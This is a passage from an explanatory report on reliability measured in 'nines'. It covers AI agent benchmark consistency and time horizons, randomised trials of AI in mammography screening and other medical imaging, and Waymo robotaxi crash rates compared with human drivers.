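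More runs would do little to make the averages more precise. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the uncertainty that comes from differences between tasks from the uncertainty that comes from chance within each task. (Both of them also worked on Thinkingbox.) For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of pass@1 is

(τ² + average of p(1 − p)/N) / M,

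where p is the success rate on a task and τ² is the variance of p from task to task. Extra runs reduce only the term with N in it. For Claude Opus 5 that term is at most about 2% of the total, so even 200 runs per task would leave the standard error at about 1.9 percentage points. To estimate how well the model does similar work in general, researchers would need more tasks. More runs help only if they want to know its success rate on these 507 tasks.

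### Why the same agent succeeds once and then fails

Language models choose words partly at random. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing this randomness makes agents more reliable. They used OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks in which the agent looks at screenshots, clicks and types. Their own agent, running on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten.

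Turning off random sampling in three smaller models raised pass^3 from 12.5% to 18.0% for one and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. Each model ran each task three times, and all three models still failed some tasks that they had solved in another run. Small differences in what appears on the screen may be one reason. In a separate test, purely cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

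Clearer instructions helped more consistently. Many OSWorld tasks allow several reasonable readings, and the scoring program accepts only some of them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success:

| Model | pass^3, original instructions | pass^3, clarified instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |

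The researchers used the scoring program's code to help write the clarifications. They tried not to make the tasks trivial, but part of the gain may still come from hints that no ordinary user could give. In another test, a simulated user explained what had gone wrong after each failure and allowed up to five retries. Kimi's pass^3 then rose to 63.4%, compared with 49.6% when it was told only that it had failed. For vague requests, an agent that asks a question may therefore be more dependable than one that just tries again.

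### Little progress in consistency over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether newer agents are more reliable than older ones, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 tasks involving web browsing and work with files, and from τ-bench, which has 26 airline tasks with sound answer keys. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers paraphrased the instructions, made the software tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as the format of dates. The agents also rated their own confidence after each task.

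To score consistency on a task, they take the share of runs that succeeded, p, and calculate

(2p − 1)².

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. Constant failure scores 1 because the score is meant to measure consistency separately from ability. With only five runs, the score tends to be slightly too high. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 instead of 0.

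Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Consistency remained low for every model. The group's earlier blog post gave consistency scores of 30% to 75%, but readers later found a mistake in the calculation as stated in the preprint, so those figures may be out of date. Agents tended to use the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Most handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased a request.

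Newer agents did improve in other ways. The confidence they report is closer to their actual success rate, and the newest agents break fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation. On GAIA, however, newer agents are no better at giving their correct answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. A company needs agents that can do this if it wants people to review only the doubtful cases.

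Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they connected the models to tools in only one way per benchmark. They used a language model to judge rule-breaking, and it may have made mistakes. They also turned off random sampling wherever the developer allowed it, which may make the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

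The number of runs also limits what these results can show. Five runs of GAIA's 165 tasks make 825 trials, so by the rule of three, even a perfect record would establish at most 2.4 nines. The limit for the 26 airline tasks is 1.6 nines. An experiment of this size can show that an agent is far from three nines, but not that it has reached them.

### The case for three to five nines

Rabanser and colleagues think that where an agent works unattended and the stakes are high, its accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999%, or three to five nines, before the pattern of its failures stopped being a problem. They don't believe that agents based on language models are on track to get there. In other settings, 99% accuracy might be enough, even if the remaining failures are unpredictable.

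Claude Opus 5 has the best pass@1 on Thinkingbox, at 66.5%, or half a nine. To reach three nines (99.9%) on the same tasks, it would have to fail 335 times less often.

The researchers chose the three-to-five-nines figure by judgement and didn't derive it from an accepted level of harm. The failure rate it allows per task happens to match the range for SIL 3 and SIL 4 in IEC 61508, but those limits cover only dangerous failures of safety functions that a plant rarely uses. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would fail about once a day at three nines and about once every 100 days at five. Whether either rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does.

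Rabanser and colleagues also give reasons why they could be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they made it before running the experiments. Very high accuracy might be enough, whatever the pattern of failures. And reliability could be improving quickly in absolute terms, even if it improves more slowly than accuracy. They set a lower standard when a person reviews the agent's work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant, even though they would not let it work alone.

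### Longer tasks and higher success rates

Agents fail more often on longer tasks. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, measures this with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it currently has too few tasks that long, so a few successes or failures on the longest tasks can change the estimate a lot.

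The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model for converting a 50% horizon into horizons at other success rates. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of a skilled person's work. Success then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays. If T is the 50% horizon, the agent succeeds with probability s on tasks of length

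t = T × log₂(1/s).

A 16-hour horizon implies about one failure for every 23 hours of human work, or 3.1 nines of reliability per minute. To complete 16-hour tasks 99.9% of the time, the agent would need six nines per minute, which is a failure rate about 700 times lower.

METR fits a different curve, in which the log-odds of success fall steadily with the logarithm of task length. The last column of the table uses a curve of this kind that passes through METR's two estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, taking the 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours.

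| Success rate | Horizon, constant failure rate | Horizon, curve through METR's two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 16 seconds |

At an 80% success rate, Ord's model predicts a horizon about two thirds longer than METR's estimate. If the true 50% horizon is above 16 hours, the gap is larger. So the agent fails more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate would suggest. One likely reason is that length is only part of what makes a task hard. Some short tasks contain a step the agent can't do, while some long ones consist entirely of steps it does well. Thinkingbox shows a similar pattern, with many failures concentrated in particular tasks.

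The horizons at 99% and 99.9% are extrapolations, and the two methods' estimates differ by a factor of five at 99.9%. To confirm a 99.9% horizon directly, METR would need an agent to complete about 3,000 independent short tasks without failing.

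## Trials of AI in breast screening and other medical imaging

Breast screening programmes invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every two or three years. Outside the United States, two people usually read each mammogram. If it looks suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, which show whether she has cancer. The other women have no further tests, so a missed cancer may go undetected for years, until it causes symptoms or shows up on a later mammogram.

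Researchers therefore wait and count the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. Sensitivity is then

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

Germany's breast screening programme, which used two readers and no AI, found about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

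### Cancers that nobody could see

An interval cancer can occur without a reading mistake. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* explains that dense breast tissue can hide a tumour, and that some tumours develop quickly between screenings.

*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many interval cancers were visible on the earlier scan. Three experienced radiologists read the mammograms of Swiss women who later had interval cancers, mixed with 90 normal ones. Of the 119 cancer cases that the AI system could also read, the radiologists saw nothing that needed further tests in 82 (69%) and would have recalled the other 37 women (31%). Fifteen of those 37 had been given further tests after the original screening, but the tests had not found the cancer.

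This puts a rough ceiling on sensitivity. If a programme finds 70 of every 100 cancers, and 31% of the 30 it misses were visible, a reader who caught every visible cancer would find about 79, a sensitivity of only 0.7 nines.

Software could exceed this ceiling if it detected signs that radiologists cannot see, but there was little evidence that this AI system did. It gave a score of 50 or more out of 100 to 51% of the scans with visible abnormalities and to 13.4% of those without, the same share as in a comparison group of women without cancer.

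### The MASAI trial in Sweden

The strongest evidence on AI in screening comes from MASAI, the first randomised trial of its kind. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard reading by two radiologists, and later excluded 19.

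In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. They made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group (ScienceBlog's *ai catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*).

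The table uses the counts in Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (0.7 nines) | 73.8% (0.6 nines) |
| Specificity | 98.5% (1.8 nines) | 98.5% (1.8 nines) |
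| False alarms per 1,000 healthy women | 15 | 15 |

Radiologists with AI still missed about one cancer in five. The failure rate per woman screened was much lower, because few women have cancer. In the AI group, about one woman in 650 had an interval cancer after screening, which is 2.8 nines, compared with one in 570 without AI.

The trial mainly tested whether screening would miss more cancers if fewer scans were read twice. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI screening if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The measured rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI screening met that criterion. But the 12% fall, which many headlines reported, could easily be due to chance, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls it non-significant. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting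 a true fall of that size would need about 1.1 million women at Swedish rates.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from extra cancers found at screening. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have caused harm, a problem called overdiagnosis. If both groups actually had cancer at the same rate, the AI group's 82 interval cancers would mean a sensitivity of about 77% instead of 80.5%.

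Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that overdiagnosis and deaths were not endpoints of the trial. The trial's lead author, Kristina Lång, told The Straits Times in *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that researchers use interval cancers as a substitute because deaths from breast cancer take a long time to measure. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer that had grown beyond the earliest stage (38 compared with 48), but the trial was too small to show whether AI caused these differences.

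The trial also does not show how well the software works alone, since at least one radiologist read every scan. Gommers told The ASCO Post in *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI. The breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the researchers tested one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. The researchers also collected no data on race or ethnicity.

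### Routine screening in Germany

PRAIM, a study of routine screening at 12 German sites, was over four times as large as MASAI, but its radiologists chose whether to use AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM's results for 461,818 of the 463,094 women screened. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI software.

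The software tagged more than half of the scans as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these scans to be clear, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

The radiologists' freedom to choose caused a serious problem. Some used the AI viewer for scans tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked some useful functions. The AI group therefore contained too many easy scans. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to cases in which a similar scan, read by the same radiologists, could have ended up in either group:

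| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After the correction, AI was associated with about 18% more cancers found (95% confidence interval 6% to 31%). The correction changed the recall result even more, from a clear increase to a slight, non-significant decrease. Eisemann's team ran several checks, including a test for an effect where none should exist, which found almost none. But a statistical correction can account only for differences the researchers know about, whereas random assignment also balances unknown differences.

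More than half of the extra cancers were DCIS, abnormal cells that are still confined to the milk ducts. The rate of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Since some DCIS never becomes invasive, the rise in DCIS makes overdiagnosis a greater concern.

In PRAIM, the "normal" tag also had a very low apparent error rate. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans with this tag in the AI group, or one in about 7,700 (3.9 nines). But this count excludes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, and Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have data on interval cancers. If one woman in 1,000 with a "normal" tag later had an interval cancer, the figure would drop to 2.9 nines.

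### Leaving low-risk scans unread

A Spanish trial, AITIC, went further than MASAI or PRAIM and tested a strategy in which nobody reads the low-risk scans. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes it as a paired trial of 31,301 women, in which researchers compared both strategies on the same women. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists would read only about a third of the scans under the AITIC strategy.

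The AI strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for standard reading. It also recalled 15% more women, so it failed the trial's test for recalls, according to the abstract carried by the Institut national du cancer. Cancer detection and recalls both rose with ordinary mammograms, but stayed about the same with digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from several X-rays.

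Results look better still in Denmark, where cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% after the screening programme introduced AI, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. These figures compare two periods, so they can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes, such as new staff or machines.

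The four studies used different designs and workflows, but all found 1.0 to 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women when AI was used, so AI probably helps radiologists find more cancers. The evidence on false alarms is much less consistent, and only MASAI has reported how many cancers its readers missed.

### Software that reads alone

Researchers measure the software's own error rate by running it on old mammograms from women whose later health they know. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They followed the women for 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round. Many of the study's researchers work for Google.

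The software found 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader 43.7%. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%, or 57 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women compared with 48. Both sensitivities are far below those in MASAI because Kelly's team also counted cancers that doctors found at the next screening, three years later. The choice of which cancers to count changes the software's result enormously:

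| Cancers counted | Number | Sensitivity of the software | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at that screening | 876 | 91.3% | 1.1 |
| Also interval cancers | 1,212 | about 73% | 0.6 |
| Also found at the next screening | 2,001 | 54.1% | 0.3 |

The middle row is calculated from the shares that Kelly and colleagues report for each type of cancer. The first row makes the software look more accurate than it is because it excludes every cancer the human readers missed. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* compares six studies that reported such error rates. Two counted only cancers found at screening, and the others followed the women for 12 or 24 months, so their sensitivities are not directly comparable.

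The middle row is closest to the way MASAI counted. By that measure, the two human readers together found 876 of the 1,212 cancers (72%), about as many as the software found alone. But the software would have recalled 6.5% of women, while the screening programme recalled only 4.0%.

A flag on an old scan is also weaker evidence than a diagnosis. The software flagged 25% of the future interval cancers. It marked the correct breast in 88% of those cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, but the exact spot in only 58%. If doctors had recalled these women at the time, further tests might not have found anything.

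Human readers and the software missed different cancers. When the software replaced the second reader in a simulation, the human and software together found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but missed 40 that the two humans had found. The change would also have cut reading time by about a third, even though readers disagreed more often and senior staff would have had to settle 60% more cases.

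How well AI compares with radiologists also depends on where the radiologists' results come from. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations, reports that AI beat radiologists when they read a selected set of scans in an experiment, but only matched them when researchers used the radiologists' original decisions from real screening. Radiologists may read differently in an experiment, where they know that no patient depends on the answer.

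In November 2026, England launched a larger trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026)) at 30 sites (The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026)). English women wait three years between screenings, so more interval cancers appear, at a rate of 2.9 per 1,000 women in Kelly's NHS data. At that rate, about 700,000 women would be enough to detect a 12% fall in interval cancers if half of them are screened with AI and the researchers follow everyone for three years.

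### New hospitals and new machines

A network can do worse at a new hospital because the scans differ from those it was trained on. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, measures performance by the AUC, the probability that the software scores a random scan with cancer higher than a random scan without. The average AUC was about 0.89, but the review estimates that it could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. The review therefore recommends that each screening programme test the software on its own scans before using it.

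A newer mammography machine, even from the same manufacturer, can disrupt an AI system's performance. In Kelly's study, Google's software recalled 6.3% of women whose scans came from an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those whose scans came from a newer one. A Swiss study of scans from 2022 and 2023 is titled after its finding, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*.

Kelly and colleagues then ran the software at 12 London sites, without letting it affect care. They had set its threshold on scans from 2016, and the new scans dated from 2023. In the first two weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After the team raised the threshold, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The software still ranked the scans as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 counting only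 cancers found at that screening, so the problem was mainly the threshold.

A threshold is easy to adjust once somebody notices the problem. If it is too low, the excess recalls show up within days. A threshold that is too high is more dangerous because the missed cancers may go unnoticed until they appear as interval cancers years later.

Sometimes a network learns clues that don't work at other hospitals. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.93 on other X-rays from the same two systems but only 0.82 on those from a third. Pneumonia was far more common at one of the two training systems than at the other, and networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. Recognising the hospital was therefore a useful clue only in the training data.

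### Eye scans and chest X-rays without a doctor

In some clinics, software already makes the first decision without a specialist. The best-known example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. Sánchez reports that one program, in the trial that supported its US approval, examined 900 people with diabetes and reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, both about one nine. If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the program would miss about 13 of them and wrongly refer about 84 people without it.

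Results from ordinary clinics vary much more. In Thailand, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested Google software on more than 7,600 patients in the national screening programme. The software detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who checked its results. But in a 2021 study by Aaron Lee and colleagues, the sensitivity of seven software products ranged from 51% to 86% on photographs from nearly 24,000 American veterans.

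When Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied the early use of their program in Thai clinics, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Rejecting poor images avoids mistakes, but the patients still need an examination, and sensitivity measured only on gradable images excludes those patients.

Chest X-rays pose a different problem because one image can show dozens of conditions, so developers have tried to automate only the easiest decision, clearing an X-ray as completely normal. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested such a program on X-rays from 1,529 Danish patients. Specialist chest radiologists provided the reference answers.

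| | X-rays | Wrongly cleared by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Critical finding | 617 | 1 (0.2%) |
| Any abnormality | 1,100 | 10 (0.9%) |

One miss in 617 is a miss rate of 0.16%, or 2.8 nines, which is one of the best results in medical imaging. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.8%, so the test establishes only 2.1 nines. The original hospital reports missed about 6% of the critical findings.

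The program achieved this by clearing very few X-rays. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, which would have saved radiologists just 8% of their work on X-rays. Of the 130 X-rays it cleared in total, 10 (1 in 13) were abnormal, including one that was critical. Most X-rays at these hospitals were abnormal, so a "normal" result would be more trustworthy in a healthier group.

### General-purpose models

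Each of these programs does one narrow job, but people also show medical scans to chatbots. Suvrankar Datta and colleagues tested several chatbots on 50 difficult cases, each with a single diagnosis, in *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025). Qualified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. A few months later, the same group reported 51% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the first model to score higher than the trainees.

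These scores are about a year old, and models have improved quickly on most other tests, so current models may do better. The test is also small and deliberately hard, which makes it a poor guide to how often a chatbot would miss a cancer in ordinary screening, where nearly all scans are normal. None of the trials above used a general-purpose model.

Access to a model that diagnoses better than doctors may not improve their diagnoses. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors diagnosed difficult cases from written descriptions. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some doctors used poor prompts or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but didn't test these explanations.

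### When readers follow wrong advice

The opposite mistake, accepting a wrong suggestion, is called automation bias. Sánchez describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

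| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The size of the effect may not carry over to clinics, because real software would rarely be wrong in 30% of cases and no patient depended on these readings. In another experiment, wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

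Software can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. In an eye-tracking study, ten NHS readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. On the cancers that the software did not mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

This weakens the case for treating a radiologist as an independent backup. If the software misses 20 of 100 cancers, then at the sensitivities in that study, a radiologist reading without AI would find about 14 of them, but one who had seen the software's output would find only about 8. For patients to be better off overall, the software's marks would have to reveal more than six extra cancers among the other 80. MASAI suggests that they can, because its results already include any harm from automation bias.

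PRAIM provides weak evidence of the same effect in routine screening. Among scans that the software tagged as normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 when at least one of them used the AI viewer, and 2.3 per 10,000 when neither did. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 20, and scans were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The software's "safety net" was designed to limit the problem by showing an alert only after the radiologist had made a decision. Radiologists overruled about half of those alerts, and nobody will know how often the radiologists were right until the follow-up is complete.

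Relying on AI may also make doctors perform worse without it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who used a camera to check patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. Other changes, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some or all of the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital whose software fails or goes offline could have a higher miss rate than before it bought the software.

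## Crashes of driverless robotaxis compared with human drivers

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to correct its mistakes, so its crash record shows how often the whole system fails on public roads. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has the longest public record in the United States. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calls these "rider-only" miles and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

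| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Reduction in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.7 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 0.7 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 1.3 |

The figures include crashes that other people caused. For injury crashes, Waymo's record is 6.2 nines per mile, compared with 5.4 for human drivers.

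The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction is smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human figures come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo limits them to passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, used the same approach.

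Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. In an invented example, human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 elsewhere, and do 10% of their driving downtown, so their average rate is 2.4. If Waymo's cars do half of their driving downtown, the fair human benchmark is 4 crashes per million miles.

The human benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a robotaxi fleet's record includes every crash that any of its cars is in. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. Comparing a fleet with the lower figure would make its crash rate relative to human drivers look about 1.7 times as high as it was.

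Differences in crash reporting are harder to correct for. Operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and until June 2025 they had to include almost any physical contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Human drivers report far less, and NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Waymo therefore adjusts its estimate of the human injury crash rate upward by 47% (1/0.68). Without this correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

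Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. Human crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage estimates are yearly averages.

### Three serious crashes

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than the human benchmark, which implies that its cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58.

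Chance alone could easily have made that count higher or lower. If a fleet has m serious crashes on average over this distance, the probability of three or fewer is

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6).

The probability of three or fewer crashes is 2.5% when m is 8.8, and the probability of three or more is 2.5% when m is 0.62. The 95% interval for Waymo's true average is therefore 0.62 to 8.8 crashes, which is 85% to 99% below 58, or 0.8 to 2.0 powers of ten.

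Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes at the end of 2025, after 170.7 million miles. This is better than the earlier estimate, and it also implies three serious crashes, so no new ones have entered the count. Some recent crashes may be missing because Waymo adds a crash to this category only once it has a police report confirming the injury. Until then, Waymo marks it as "unknown".

Two later crashes would double the count from three to six if both qualify as serious. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo (The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*). In November, a car in Phoenix hit one of two Waymos waiting at an intersection and pushed it into the other. One person had life-threatening injuries (The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*). Waymo's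 method counts vehicles, so the Phoenix crash would add two to the total.

### Why deaths cannot yet be compared

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it says it hasn't driven far enough for a difference to be statistically significant. A rough calculation supports this. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurers' research body IIHS, counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in four of Waymo's areas, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.

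At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet with the same true rate would have two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 6% of the time, so even two would not be clear evidence of a lower rate. A test would need about 900 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate half that of human drivers. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would take another three years to reach that total.

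At least one person has died in a crash involving a robotaxi. *Data* (2026), an Arizona news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and fell into the road. Another car then hit the motorcyclist and drove away.

Waymo has also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulations covered only crashes that people caused, so they don't measure how often the software would make fatal mistakes that people wouldn't.

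### An independent count

Teoh and colleagues' study is the main independent check on Waymo's claims. They started with 1,692 NHTSA reports covering all US operators from July 2021 to December 2024, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, and those that were not actual crashes.

For the remaining 736 crashes, three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Two of the three had to agree on the answer, and all three discussed any crash on which no two agreed. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

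| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

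Overall, Waymo's crash rate is about a third of the human rate, a reduction of 0.5 powers of ten, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75% fewer crashes. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each area gives a 67% reduction, so differences in where people and Waymo drive do not distort the total.

Austin's two crashes are too few to show whether robotaxis crash more or less often than human drivers. The true rate there could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. San Francisco has enough crashes to suggest a real reduction, but the interval for that reduction runs from 4% to 58%.

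These reductions are smaller than Waymo's mainly because the study includes minor crashes. For injury crashes, Teoh's team found 81% fewer, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. In many minor crashes, another vehicle hits a robotaxi from behind, which the robotaxi's software can do little to prevent. Waymo cars drove into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often, a reduction that could be due to chance.

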